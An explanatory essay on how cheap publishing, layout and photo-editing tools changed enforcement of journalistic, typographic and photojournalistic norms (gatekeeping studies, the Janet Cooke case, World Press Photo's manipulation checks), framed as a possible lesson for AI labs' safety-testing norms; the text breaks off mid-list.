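# What happened to professional norms when media production tools became cheap, and what it suggests for AI safety norms

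## What professional norms were and what enforced them before cheap tools

A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of an occupation expect one another to follow and can punish one another for breaking. Newspaper reporters expected colleagues to check claims before publication. Photographers expected colleagues not to alter the content of news pictures, and typesetters had strict standards for spacing and hyphens. Until the mid-1980s, nearly everyone who published to a large audience worked inside an organisation that could enforce such rules, because publishing took machines that few people owned and skills that took years to learn. Cheap tools then removed the need for those machines and skills, one craft at a time.

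| Year | Product | Work it opened to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Aldus PageMaker, page-layout software for the Apple Macintosh | Typesetting and page make-up |
| 1990 | Adobe Photoshop, image-editing software | Darkroom printing and retouching |
| 1999 | Blogger, a free web-publishing service | Publishing text without an editor or a press |
| 2009 | iPhone 3GS, the first iPhone to record video | Filming news without a camera crew |

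Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, have norms such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. A lab can dismiss staff who skip a test, but it has no such power over outsiders, and anyone can already download, run and modify the many capable models whose parameters their developers have published (open-weight models). The media trades went through something similar, so their history may help to predict how AI safety norms will fare. How much it helps depends on whether the labs enforce their norms by the same means as newspapers did, and on whether the stakes are comparable, since a single misuse of a powerful model might do far more damage than a careless blog post.

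How much readers can rely on published work depends on both compliance and coverage. Among work by people bound by a norm, compliance is the share that follows it. Coverage is the share of all published work that comes from those people. Suppose a town's only news source is a daily paper that runs 100 local stories a week. The paper requires its reporters to telephone anyone they accuse of wrongdoing, and 95 of the stories meet the rule. Compliance is 95% and coverage is 100%. Then residents start posting 300 reports a week of their own on the web. The paper's reporters are as careful as ever, so compliance is still 95% and a survey of the newsroom would find no change, but coverage has dropped to 25%.

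Gatekeepers, the people or organisations whose approval an author needs to publish, kept coverage high. A newspaper had several of them.

### A story and its photograph in about 1980

Sexsmith's *Endangered species* reconstructs the copy desk of Toronto's *Globe and Mail* in 1972. About 15 men in ties sat around a horseshoe-shaped table called the rim, with the "slot" editor and his colleagues inside the curve. At least six people read a story on its way from notepad to newspaper. Large dailies still worked in much this way in 1980, although the machinery supporting the copy desk was changing.

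The reporter first decided whom to ask and what to leave out, then handed the copy to an assigning editor, usually the city editor for local news. That editor could send the story back, give it to someone else or kill it, and also controlled most of what a reporter wanted: good assignments, a byline and support for putting a story on the front page. A national reporter at the *Washington Post* told the paper's ombudsman (its in-house critic) that the front page was "the route to advancement and favor" (Green 1981, *The Players*).

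The copy desk checked the story next. Nieman Reports, a journalism quarterly, describes the copyreader as a second check on taste, libel, accuracy and clarity, who then followed the story through galley proofs (trial prints of the set type), page proofs and the first copies off the press. Copy editors could not fire anybody, but they could query a fact, cut a paragraph or hold a story until someone answered. Some could also reject a story. At UCLA's student newspaper in the 1950s, the copy section could impale a rejected story on a metal spike, according to the Daily Bruin (2019), which adds that its editors now rarely do so, if ever.

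Photographs went through a separate process. The photographer brought back film, the darkroom developed it, and a picture editor chose a frame from a sheet of small prints. Whoever made the final print lightened some areas and darkened others, and a retoucher might go over it with an airbrush. The picture editor could reject the picture, and the photographer would then lose the credit. Anyone who doubted a print could check it against the negative, which stayed on file. But the people best placed to notice an alteration were the few who had the skill to make one.

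Typesetters then turned the edited copy into columns of type, and on many papers by 1980 compositors pasted those columns onto the page by hand. Typesetters and compositors enforced the rules of their craft and caught misspellings, and proofreaders compared the result with the copy. None of them had authority over the story's accuracy. After the presses started, an editor who found an error in an early copy could still order a new plate for the page. After that, the paper could only print a correction the next day.

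Each of these readings was a pre-publication check, in which someone other than the author inspected the work and could stop or change it before release. The checks had force because the author had no other way to reach a large audience. A reporter who quarrelled with the editors could photocopy a newsletter, but could not deliver it to 100,000 homes by morning.

### Enforcement without a licence

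Doctors and lawyers answer to licensing authorities as well as to employers. A state medical board can take away a doctor's licence, and a doctor who continues to practise without one commits a crime. American journalism has no equivalent, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from deciding who may publish. In 1926 the body now called the Society of Professional Journalists borrowed the American Society of Newspaper Editors' *Canons of Journalism* (1922) as its own first code. The editors' society revised the canons in 1975 as a "Statement of Principles", whose preamble argues that newspaper people carry a particular responsibility because the First Amendment gives the people a constitutional right through their press.

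The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) has never had the means to enforce its code of ethics. Employers fire reporters for plagiarism or for taking gifts, but "an association of volunteers cannot", according to SPJ's own guidance. The society also has no procedure for investigating complaints or disciplining its members (iMediaEthics, *New Ethics Code for U.S. Society of Professional Journalists*). Members approved a sixth revision in October 2026, the code's centenary year, with 93% in favour (SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter, *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges*, 2026). The drafters wanted to offer guidance to independent "creator journalists" as well as newsroom staff, but the code remains voluntary (Noveck, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, 2026). In the terms above, the revision widens the code's audience without adding to its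 coverage, because the code carries no penalty and so binds nobody.

Employers enforced codes of this kind through the employment contract. *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (Ethics and Journalism, 2026) reports that many hundreds of newsrooms, often small ones, have adopted or adapted the society's text, and once a newsroom adopts a rule it can discipline people for breaking it. Employers valued the norm for the sake of their reputation. Readers had no way to check most of what they read, and Singer (2010) argues in *Norms and the Network* that their trust rested less on the individual journalist than on the name of the paper. Journalists vetted the information and the institution vetted their work, so Singer calls the institution "a gate-keeper for the gate-keeper".

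### What happened at the gate

The term "gatekeeper" came into the study of news through the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who had noticed that items pass along channels with "gates" where fixed rules or particular people decide what goes through. *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964) reprints the 1950 study that tested the idea. David Manning White, a journalism teacher, persuaded the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000 to save every piece of news-agency copy he rejected between 6 and 13 February 1949. At one o'clock each morning, after finishing his pages, the editor, whom the study calls "Mr. Gates", went through the rejected copy and wrote on each piece why he had turned it down.

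The paper printed 1,297 of the roughly 12,400 column inches of copy that came in that week, about a tenth. Mr. Gates wrote "He's too Red" on one story and "Don't care for suicides" on another. White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective", and generations of journalism students learned it that way.

White's own table supports a more mundane reading. Of the 1,333 reasons he tallied, 640 were lack of space or time, and another 172 were decisions to wait for a fuller version. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, make the same objection. They add that Mr. Gates was a single informant who also taught part-time in White's department, that he chose among similar agency stories, and that later studies found the mix of subjects he printed largely matched the mix the agencies had sent him. If they are right, he rejected stories mainly because the page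 was small. That matters for what came later, because a website has no such space limit and needs no one to decide what to leave out.

White's study shows what an editor rejected. *Social Control in the Newsroom* (Breed, 1955) examines how reporters learned to write what editors would accept. Warren Breed, a sociologist who had worked on newspapers, interviewed about 120 newsmen, mostly in the northeastern United States, at papers selling between 10,000 and 100,000 copies a day. He divided professional norms into technical norms, for gathering, writing and editing news efficiently, and ethical norms, such as accuracy, fairness and impartiality.

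None of the papers had a training programme for new reporters. Recruits told Breed that they learned "by osmosis", by reading their own paper, noticing what the editor cut, and occasionally getting an indirect reprimand. Dismissals were rare. One editor had fired two men in 12 years, another could remember four firings in 15, and Breed found only one demotion. Staff did fear punishment, but Breed thought this fear influenced them less than it appeared to. Reporters conformed because they admired the older hands who had taught them, wanted promotion, and liked the work and the company. No rival group, including their union, pushed them not to conform.

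Breed's study is limited as evidence about ethics because the rules he saw reporters absorb were chiefly the publisher's "policy", the paper's slant on politics, business and labour, which often broke ethical norms. Of the 72 reporters and other non-executive staff whose views he recorded, 42 were more liberal than their paper, yet open defiance was rare. He concluded that journalists' rewards came from colleagues and superiors, not readers. Editors could protect accuracy in one story and bury an awkward strike in the next, depending on what the owner wanted. Breed acknowledged that his sample was not random, and neither he nor White measured compliance with any ethical norm. Nobody can therefore say how closely newspapers followed their own rules before 1985, so there is no baseline for a claim that standards later fell.

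Norms also marked who belonged to the profession, a use that had little to do with correcting colleagues. Singer (2015), in *Out of Bounds*, argues that journalists use ethics to tell good members of the profession from bad ones in settled times, and to decide who is a journalist at all in unsettled times. Newspaper publishers complained that radio was superficial and that its broadcasters cared more about money than citizens. Newspaper critics then said television lacked taste, and print journalists later faulted the internet for speed and unreliability and bloggers for hiding conflicts of interest. Some of these complaints were fair, but the pattern is a reason for caution, because an established trade has an interest in describing newcomers as unethical, and much of the testimony about what cheap tools did to standards comes from people whose jobs the tools threatened.

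### Fakes that got through

The chain of checks also failed, sometimes because the people running it wanted the fake. Faking a photograph took only scissors, paste and a copying camera. In the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic*, a tabloid, posed models in a studio, pasted on the faces of people in the news, and ran the results as "composographs". In the 1950 Maryland Senate race, opponents of Senator Millard Tydings circulated a campaign newspaper with a composite picture that seemed to show him talking with Earl Browder, the former leader of the American Communist Party.

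The more instructive failure happened at a newspaper that cared a good deal about accuracy. On Sunday 28 September 1980, the *Washington Post* printed 892,220 copies with a front-page story by Janet Cooke about "Jimmy", an eight-year-old heroin addict who did not exist. A few days after the fraud came to light, Green traced how the story had moved through the newspaper.

The city editor, Milton Coleman, let Cooke promise the boy's mother anonymity and never asked for her name or street address. He checked only Cooke's description of an injection, which was accurate. The managing editor told Cooke to give Coleman the child's identity and joked that he himself did not want to know it. There could be no photograph, so the art director commissioned a drawing. The paper's lawyer worried that readers might trace the family, and suggested changing "Atlanta" to "the South" and cutting a mention of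 public housing, which left even less to check. Bob Woodward, who ran the local news staff, sorted stories by whether they risked libel or criminal charges, and anonymous people cannot sue. Each editor assumed that another had checked that the story was true. Vivian Aplin-Brownlee, the editor who had trained Cooke, did not see the story until it was printed, and she disbelieved it at once.

Police searched the city for 17 days and found no child. Several reporters had doubts, which Woodward attributed to professional jealousy. The *Post* entered the story for a Pulitzer Prize, which it won. People outside the *Post* exposed the story. Editors at the *Toledo Blade*, Cooke's former paper, saw that the biography sent out with the prize did not match what they knew of her. The Associated Press began asking questions, Vassar College confirmed that she had no degree from there, and within a day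 she had confessed and resigned.

Green concluded that the system "failed because it wasn't used". Ben Bradlee, the executive editor, thought no system could stop a pathological liar and still get a newspaper out on time. Bradlee had a point about daily journalism, but this story had taken weeks, and asking for an address would probably have stopped it. As a remedy, Green wrote that a reporter may promise a source confidentiality, but the promise cannot bind the editor, and the paper should not run the story if the reporter will not give the editor the source's name.

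## Desktop publishing: typesetting rules move from trained workers into software

Cheap tools reached typesetters first. Their rules concerned the look of the page. Gaps between words should be even, hyphens should not pile up down the right-hand margin, and the last line of a paragraph should not sit alone at the top of a column. Apprentices took years to learn these rules, and a proofreader or customer could send back work that fell short. The trade shrank after 1985, but many of its rules survived because programmers wrote them into software, which applied them for people who had never heard of them.

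### Three products and what they cost

An office that wanted a printed newsletter in the early 1980s sent typed copy to a type shop. An operator retyped it with codes for typeface, size and line length, and a phototypesetting machine exposed the letters onto photographic paper. Someone cut the paper into strips, waxed the backs and pasted them onto a board, which a printer then photographed to make a plate. Changes were expensive, and CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* (2006), a printing-trade column, recalls older typographers who claimed in private that authors' alterations made up half their billings.

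Three products of 1985 let offices do most of this work themselves. PageMaker, from the Seattle company Aldus, showed the page on a Macintosh screen and let the user move columns and pictures with a mouse. Apple's LaserWriter printed the page. PostScript, a language from Adobe, connected the two. A PostScript file describes a page as shapes and positions, and each printer converts these into dots at its own resolution. The same file could therefore produce a proof on the LaserWriter, at 300 dots per inch, and a much sharper final version on a professional Linotronic typesetter. Few customers bought a Linotronic, so they took their files to a service bureau, a shop that owned one.

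Paul Brainerd, who founded Aldus, said at the Computer History Museum's *Desktop Publishing Pioneer Meeting* (2017) that a print shop had needed about $100,000 for a typesetting system with terminals, and that a LaserWriter with one or two Macintoshes brought this down to $10,000. The LaserWriter accounted for $7,000 of that. According to John Warnock, a co-founder of Adobe, its parts also cost Apple $7,000, and Steve Jobs was betting that memory would soon get cheaper, which it did about two months later.

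Brainerd was selling the cheaper system, and a competitor's figures suggest a smaller drop in price. Mayell (1985), in *Notes on the Printed Letter*, told a Macintosh users' group that a medium-priced phototypesetter with a few fonts cost about as much as a fully equipped Macintosh with a LaserWriter. He ran a phototypesetting business, so he had an interest too. Both men may well have been right, since $100,000 bought a large shop's system and small shops made do with less. The change was bigger for people who owned no equipment. Mayell had just met a man who had printed his document on a copy shop's LaserWriter for $1.50 and made 100 photocopies for $6. The man also didn't have to learn typesetting codes, an advantage Brainerd thought mattered more than the price.

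Aldus first planned to sell to newspapers, because its engineers came from a company that made newspaper systems. On a sales trip they found that newspapers bought by committee and took 18 to 24 months to decide, and Aldus would have run out of money by then. The company turned to offices, newsletters and religious organisations. One religious customer in the Midwest told Brainerd that he was printing 600,000 copies a week. So PageMaker went mainly to people whom no newspaper or type shop could discipline.

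### What happened to the typesetters

Mayell expected type shops to be "busier than ever before". He reasoned that word-processing firms had multiplied even after customers could buy the machines themselves, and that busy people would still pay a professional. Official figures show he was wrong about the next few years.

| Year | Jobs in the US | Whom the figure counts | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
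| 1987 | 37,600 | Employees of firms that mainly set type for other businesses | Typesetters employed by newspapers, publishers and printers |
| 1992 | 26,100 | The same | The same |
| 1997 | 27,755 | The same | The same |
| 2006 | About 32,000 | Desktop publishers, a new occupation | Designers, editors and office staff who lay out their own pages |
| 2025 | 4,600 | Desktop publishers | The same |

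Employment at typesetting firms fell by 31% between 1987 and 1992, according to the Census Bureau's *Census of Manufactures* (1995). The census does not record causes. A recession in those years may have contributed, but a general slump in printing cannot be the whole explanation, because employment in platemaking grew by 22% over the same period. The Census Bureau's *1997 Economic Census* found slightly more typesetting employees than in 1992, which gives some support to Mayell's argument that a niche would remain. Platemaking employment fell over those five years, from 38,700 to 24,942.

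These counts leave out typesetters who worked inside other companies, and there were probably many of them. Newspaper, book and directory publishers alone still employed 18,050 prepress workers, a broader group that includes typesetters, in 2002, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*.

Some of the lost work went to people with better-paid skills. James Bessen, who wrote early desktop publishing software and later studied automation, says in Boston University School of Law's *Automation Doesn't Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020) that demand for typesetters fell while demand for graphic designers rose. Much of the rest went to people for whom layout was a small part of the job. "Desktop publisher" began as an occupation for specialists in the new software, but by 2006 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers in other occupations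 were learning to do without them. The bureau's *Desktop Publishers* projects that employment of desktop publishers will fall a further 14% by 2035 for the same reason.

Nobody counted the amateurs who took up desktop publishing. Warnock compared about 275,000 graphic artists in the United States around 1983 with some eight million users of Adobe's design software in 2017. The ratio means little, because the early figure is a personal estimate that nobody at the meeting could confirm and the later one covers the whole world. Still, people trained in the craft probably made only a small share of the world's printed pages by 2017, which means that coverage, in the sense used for newspapers, had collapsed.

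### Ransom notes and manuals

Designers compared the first amateur pages to ransom notes because so many mixed half a dozen typefaces. People filled every corner of the sheet, put boxes around things, and carried over habits from the typewriter. On a typewriter every character has the same width, so typists hit the space bar twice after a full stop to make the gap visible. They underlined for emphasis because the machine had no italics, and typed two hyphens because it had no dash. None of this made sense in a proportional typeface. Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote the typesetting program TeX, told the Computer History Museum meeting that the idea of distinguishing left and right quotation marks was "way out there for most people".

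It is impossible to say how common the ugly pages were, since nobody surveyed them and most of the complaints came from people who had done this work for a living. The programs were also partly at fault. Seybold (1987), in *The Desktop-Publishing Phenomenon*, wrote that PageMaker had only recently gained automatic hyphenation. Without it, a narrow column with straight margins has wide gaps between words, however careful the user is. He added that many developers had never heard of kerning, which means reducing the gap between pairs of letters such as A and V.

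Manuals filled some of the gap that apprenticeship had left. The best known, Robin Williams's *The Mac Is Not a Typewriter* (1990), is a thin book of rules for people with no training in typesetting: one space after a full stop, real quotation marks and dashes, italics instead of underlining. The book could not enforce its rules and influenced only readers who cared enough to buy it. But programmers can often automate rules that fit in a sentence, and over the next three decades they automated much of Williams's advice. By the mid-1990s Microsoft Word was changing straight quotation marks to curly ones as people typed. Web browsers show any run of ordinary spaces as a single space, so the double space after a full stop disappears from most web pages. In 2020 Microsoft set Word to mark the double space as an error.

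### How a craft rule becomes code

Software can easily replace two spaces with one. Spacing a paragraph evenly is harder to automate because typesetters did it by eye, so Knuth had to work out what they were judging. He wanted his own books to look good and didn't plan to sell anything. He and Michael Plass published the method in 1981 as *Breaking Paragraphs into Lines*.

To make both margins straight, a typesetter stretches or shrinks the spaces in each line until the words fit. TeX gives every space a natural width, an amount by which it can comfortably stretch, and an amount by which it can shrink. In TeX's standard ten-point type these are about 3.3, 1.7 and 1.1 points (a point is roughly 1/72 of an inch). A line of nine words has eight spaces, which together can stretch by about 13.3 points. If the words fall 6.7 points short of the margin, the line needs half of its available stretch,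 and its stretch ratio *r* is 0.5. If they fall 13.3 points short, *r* is 1. TeX then scores the line:

badness ≈ 100 × |*r*|³

A stretch ratio of 0.5 gives a badness of about 12, a ratio of 1 gives 100, and a ratio of 2 gives 800. Cubing the ratio reflects typesetters' practical knowledge that readers do not notice a slightly loose line but a very loose one spoils the paragraph. TeX uses the same formula for shrinking spaces, but will not shrink them beyond their limit.

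The program then compares ways of breaking the whole paragraph. Suppose one way gives a perfect line followed by a line with a ratio of 1, and another gives two lines with a ratio of 0.5. The total badness is 100 for the first and 24 for the second, so TeX picks the two slightly loose lines. A program that fills one line at a time would choose the perfect line and then have to accept the looser line after it.

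TeX actually adds 10 to each line's badness and squares the result before totalling, which widens the gap further (12,200 against 968). It also adds 2,500 for a line that ends in a hyphen and a further 10,000 when two lines in a row do, which turns the rule against piling up hyphens into a number. Knuth chose these values by judgement, and users can change them, but people who have never opened the manual get his judgement by default.

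A paragraph with 30 places where a line might end has over a billion combinations of breaks. TeX avoids checking them one by one by working through the text and storing, for each possible break, only the best-scoring set of earlier breaks that leads to it. It can drop the others because the choice of earlier breaks doesn't affect how the lines that follow are scored.

TeX spread among people who had no training in typesetting and no employer to insist on it. Its creator, Knuth, put it in the public domain, and it was taken up in Eastern Europe, Iran, Turkey and other places where users could not afford commercial systems. He guesses that over 95% of mathematical documents of the past 30 years have used it, and few mathematicians would call that far off. Office software was slower to catch up, and commercial layout programs mostly chose line breaks one line at a time until Adobe's InDesign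 (1999), which chooses breaks for several lines together.

### Checkers, templates and defaults

Spelling was easier to automate than spacing. A basic spelling checker looks up each word in a stored list and marks the ones it cannot find. It does the proofreader's most tedious work in a second, but it misses every mistake that is itself a word, such as "there" for "their". Roger Mitton's *Spelling Checkers, Spelling Correctors and the Misspellings of Poor Spellers* (1987) found that about 40% of the errors in 925 handwritten school essays were of this kind. The share may differ in news copy, but the weakness is the same, because finding such an error means knowing what the writer intended.

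Templates reduced the number of pages that mixed too many typefaces. A newsletter template sets the margins, the columns and two or three compatible typefaces in advance, so a bad layout is harder to produce. Default settings affect even more people, since they apply to everyone who never changes them. When Microsoft changed Word's default typeface from Times New Roman to Calibri in 2007, the look of office documents changed around the world.

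Defaults can also keep a rule from spreading, even after it is built into software. Word has been able to hyphenate automatically for decades, but Microsoft ships it with that feature switched off, and justified Word documents still often have wide gaps between words. Microsoft's choice of default has therefore influenced ordinary pages more than any manual.

A newspaper copy editor could hold a story, but none of these software features can stop publication. When TeX cannot fit a line, it lets the words stick out into the margin, writes a warning in a log file and produces the page anyway. Word underlines a misspelling in red but still prints it on request.

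### Rules that need information from outside the file

The line-breaking formula needs only the widths of the letters and the column, which are already in the document. The rule that a reporter must telephone anyone accused of wrongdoing is simple to state, but no layout program could tell whether the call took place. PageMaker would have typeset Janet Cooke's invented story as neatly as a true one. Fairness and harm are harder still to check, because an editor has to know what the story leaves out, or who might recognise an unnamed family from a street and a job.

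The same division exists within typography. Choosing a typeface that suits a funeral notice, or deciding which of six announcements deserves the large headline, depends on what the text means, and amateurs kept getting these choices wrong long after their word spacing had become respectable. The boundary also moves. Hyphenation took a person who knew how a word sounded until Frank Liang's doctoral thesis at Stanford (1983) reduced it to about 4,500 letter patterns, which found 89% of the hyphens in a pocket dictionary with almost no false ones.

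The people who built the tools noticed the same split. Larry Tesler, who had worked at Xerox and Apple, told the Computer History Museum meeting that publishing had changed beyond recognition but many of its aesthetic traditions had survived. Jonathan Seybold, a publishing analyst whose father wrote about kerning, said that making everybody a publisher destroys the jobs of editors and checkers. Brainerd, who had a master's degree in journalism, had learned as a student that the press owes the public the truth. He said he had been proud of extending the power of the press and was now frightened by the misinformation arriving in his inbox. His engineers had turned his experience of paste-up into on-screen controls, but it is hard to see how they could have built what he learned about press ethics into the software.

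These were recollections from a meeting held six months after a bitter presidential election, and not everyone agreed. Richard Ying, who had worked on newspaper systems, said people had once warned that Gutenberg's press would corrupt morals, and he expected later generations to correct the mistakes of this one. He may be right, but those corrections would come from readers and institutions rather than from the layout program.

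Typesetting rules are technical norms in Breed's terms. They are largely matters of taste, and breaking them hurts nobody, so the history of desktop publishing cannot show that ethical norms would spread in the same way. But whether software can apply a rule depends on the information the rule requires, which is available to software for some rules with moral weight and not for some questions of taste. Plagiarism software, for example, can find copied sentences by matching text, although a person still has to decide whether the copying was dishonest.

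Typography could also mislead readers more than the objection assumes. Before 1985, a professionally set page was a weak sign that somebody had spent money on it and that several people had read it. CreativePro describes how quickly that sign became unreliable. Designers' clients mistook laser-printed drafts for finished jobs and began quibbling over details, and one typesetter started printing drafts on blue paper so that nobody would be misled. Someone reading a polished newsletter from a stranger had no similar warning.

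A better reason to doubt that the success of TeX and spelling checkers would carry over to ethics is that it depended on users wanting the help. People who write a newsletter want it to look good and have no spelling mistakes, so they leave the software's help switched on. Someone fabricating a story doesn't want a tool that checks it. Photoshop won't open images of some banknotes, which is one of the few cases in which a maker of media software built in a rule that users might want to break.

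## News photographs: a ban on altering images, backed by dismissal and forensic checks

The February 1982 cover of *National Geographic* showed camel riders passing the pyramids of Giza. To fit Gordon Gahan's horizontal photograph onto the vertical cover, the magazine's staff moved one pyramid closer to another using a Scitex machine, a computer system for preparing colour pages. A Scitex cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and few publishers had one. Eight years later, anyone with a Macintosh could buy Photoshop and make the same change.

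The editor, Wilbur Garrett, defended the cover by comparing the change to moving the photographer a few feet to one side after the event. Photographers are free to choose where they stand, but stepping sideways shifts everything in the frame, including the camels, and still records a real view. Nobody at Giza could have seen the view on the cover. Tom Kennedy, who became the magazine's director of photography in 1987, later called the alteration a mistake that the magazine would not repeat. In 2016 Susan Goldberg, then the editor, told readers that the outcry had been deserved.

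As altering pictures became easy, other news organisations also wrote down a rule against it and dismissed people who broke it. The best-known contest for news photographs began comparing entries with the original camera files. Software did not spread this rule to amateurs as it had spread typesetting rules, and the rule bound only photographers who could lose a job, a client or a prize.

### Codes and dismissals

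The National Press Photographers Association, the main American body for the trade, adopted a statement in 1991 that any electronic change to a picture's editorial content breached its ethics. The Associated Press (AP) introduced a similar rule at about the same time. The association, like the Society of Professional Journalists, could not dismiss anyone, but newspapers and agencies dismissed photographers even for small alterations.

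On 31 March 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page picture by staff photographer Brian Walski of a British soldier near Basra gesturing to a crowd of Iraqi civilians. Walski had combined two frames on his laptop because he liked the soldier in one and a man carrying a child in the other. The *Hartford Courant*, which belonged to the same company, also ran the picture, and an employee there noticed that some of the civilians in the background appeared twice. Walski admitted combining the images when his editors reached him, and the *Times* fired him.

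In August 2006, Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelancer, supplied Reuters with a picture of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air raid. Bloggers saw the same curls of smoke repeating across the sky, a sign of Photoshop's clone tool, which copies one part of a picture over another. Hajj said he had only been trying to remove dust. Reuters stopped using him, found a second altered picture, and withdrew all 920 of his photographs from sale.

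The AP was stricter with Narciso Contreras, a freelancer who had shared in its Pulitzer Prize for pictures of the war in Syria. Contreras told the agency in January 2014 that he had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a rebel fighter. The AP examined nearly 500 of his other pictures and found no other alterations, but it cut ties with him and took his work off sale.

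No editor stopped any of these pictures before publication. As with Janet Cooke's invented story, people outside the normal chain of checks discovered the alterations, except that Contreras disclosed his own. Editors could get strong proof of an alteration, because a photographer's camera usually holds the untouched frame. We can't tell from these cases how well dismissal deterred others, since nobody knows how many altered pictures went unnoticed.

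### Agreement on content, none on toning

In 2014 World Press Photo, the Amsterdam foundation that runs the contest, wanted to know whether the profession had a common standard. For *The Integrity of the Image*, Campbell (2014) consulted 45 people in 15 countries, mostly directors of photography, senior picture editors and agency staff, with some forensic experts. He also collected written codes where he could find them.

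Everyone agreed that nobody may add anything to a news photograph or take anything out of it. The usual exceptions were dust on the sensor, scratches on a scanned negative and, at some organisations, faces or number plates that an editor had to blur. Fashion photography had no such rule. Most organisations relied on custom instead of a written policy, and Campbell received only two written policies from outside North America. The customs still matched the written codes closely.

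The agreement is impressive, but it came from people in charge, who described what their organisations required rather than what photographers did. Campbell approached 95 people and fewer than half took part. Editors willing to discuss ethics with a researcher probably take it more seriously than most.

They also had no common standard for toning, the lightening, darkening and colouring of parts of a picture. All of them allowed "minor" changes and forbade "excessive" ones, but none could say where minor changes became excessive. In 2006 *The Charlotte Observer* fired Patrick Schneider for turning a brownish sky behind a firefighter bright orange. Stepan Rudik lost a World Press Photo prize in 2010 for removing one small detail. He had also corrected the colours, straightened the picture and darkened its edges, but those changes did not count against him.

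Editors often allowed any change that printers used to make in the darkroom. Campbell thought this was a poor test, because a skilled printer could fake almost anything there. He also argued that a digital camera produces no original image to compare an altered one with. Each point on a camera's sensor records only one colour, red, green or blue, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring points. If the four nearest green readings are 38, 42, 44 and 36, the software fills in their average, 40. About two-thirds of the colour values in a digital picture are estimated this way.

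Comparing a picture with the camera's file can still be useful even though, as Campbell rightly says, every digital picture has been processed. The estimate of 40 is based on light that reached the sensor very close by, whereas a cloned puff of smoke is there because the photographer wanted it. The camera's file may not be a perfect record of the scene, but it preserves what the camera recorded before anyone had a reason to change it.

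A dispute over the contest's 2012 Photo of the Year showed how useful the camera's original file could be. A critic claimed that Paul Hansen had assembled his picture of a funeral in Gaza from several others, so World Press Photo asked independent experts to examine it. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, found retouching of colour and tone but no sign of compositing. Eduard de Kam, a Dutch specialist, found every pixel in the same place as in the camera's file. WVTF's *Photographer defends prize winning photo of Gaza funeral* (2013) reported both findings. Critics still complained that the toning was excessive, which a comparison with the file could not settle.

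### How World Press Photo checks an entry

After the Hansen dispute, the contest began checking images without waiting for an accusation. World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters* explains that the contest introduced its first rule on manipulation in 2009 and since 2014 has required camera files from every photographer whose work reaches the late rounds. The procedure below is for the 2026 contest.

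After regional juries narrow the entries to World Press Photo's contest, the remaining photographers must send the file "as recorded by the camera" or be eliminated. *Judging Procedures 2026 Contest* accepts a single frame from photographers who shot in RAW, a format that stores the sensor's readings before the camera turns them into a picture. Those who shot in JPEG, the usual compressed format, must send seven frames in a row, with the entry in the middle. Phone pictures must come as an unedited series straight from the phone, and film photographers must supply a contact sheet. World Press Photo doesn't explain the seven-frame rule, but the likely reason is that a JPEG is easy to edit and save again, while faking six matching neighbours takes much more work.

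Two independent analysts then compare the original with the entry. World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* describes how they do this in Photoshop, the program that made alteration cheap. They load both versions as layers, line them up and switch between them. They also use blending modes, which combine two layers by a formula. Difference mode, for example, subtracts one layer's brightness from the other's at every point, so areas that match come out as 0, which is black. If a photographer has covered a shadow with a copied patch of wall, and the brightness there is 60 in the original and 130 in the entry, the result is 70 and the missing shadow shows up as a pale shape.

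Toning leaves traces over the whole picture, so the analysts need other methods to detect it. They compare the histograms of the original and the edited picture, which count the pixels at each level of brightness. If the photographer has darkened a background until the people in it disappear, many pixels that had different values in the original will be close to black in the edited version. The analysts can then lighten the original to see what the darkening hid.

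The last step depends on what the analysts find. If the photographer added, moved or removed something, World Press Photo itself excludes the entry and any others from the same photographer. If the problem is toning, the analysts show the pictures to the global jury of seven professionals, who decide whether the change is significant. Jurors therefore still apply the toning rule, on which there is no agreement, but no longer apply the rule against adding, moving or removing things, which everyone accepts.

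The contest also used bans in place of dismissal, since it does not employ its entrants. Under the rules in force in 2018, a photographer it had excluded twice could not enter again for five years. Four people had received that ban by then, according to World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018).

### How many late-round entries failed

| Contest | Entries checked | Out for adding or removing content | Out for toning or colour | Share out for either reason |
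|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 125 | No breakdown | No breakdown | 8% |
| 2015 | 100 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 22 | 17% |
| 2017 | 169 | 14 | 16 | 18% |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 | 4 | 15% |
| 2024 | 141 | 9 | 29 | 27% |

The 2014 figure comes from PhotoShelter's *This Contest Winner Looks Like a Movie Poster (And That’s Good)* (2014), which lists 10 exclusions. The other figures come from World Press Photo's reports. Press accounts give slightly different percentages. iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries* (2015) has 22% for 2015, which fits if the count includes two entrants who failed to send their files. TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* (2016) gives 16% for 2016, rounded down from 16.7%. World Press Photo's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016) also lists four exclusions for changes of hue. If these were in addition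 to the other 29, the share was 19%.

The jump from 8% to 20% probably does not mean that standards collapsed in a single year. Lars Boering, who had just become World Press Photo's managing director, told Crawford (2015), in *What Happened At the World Press Photo Contest?*, that 2015 was the first year in which technicians checked every picture, and that a year earlier they had checked only suspicious ones. But Campbell wrote that an independent expert had compared all the final-round pictures in 2014. Whichever account is right, the contest was still working out how to check pictures, and more thorough checks find more alterations.

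The toning column is also hard to interpret because jurors decide these cases by vote, so a stricter jury excludes more of the same pictures. Toning exclusions fell to four in 2018 and stood at 29 in 2024. World Press Photo said in 2016 that it thought juries were getting stricter. The column for added or removed content depends less on taste and shows no steady trend, with shares of 12% in 2015, 4% in 2016, 13% in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

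PhotoShelter found it scary to extrapolate from the contest to every picture that news agencies send out each day. There are several reasons to resist doing so:

- **Selection.** Jurors pick late-round pictures for visual force, and a photographer who has darkened the sky may well have a better chance of getting that far.
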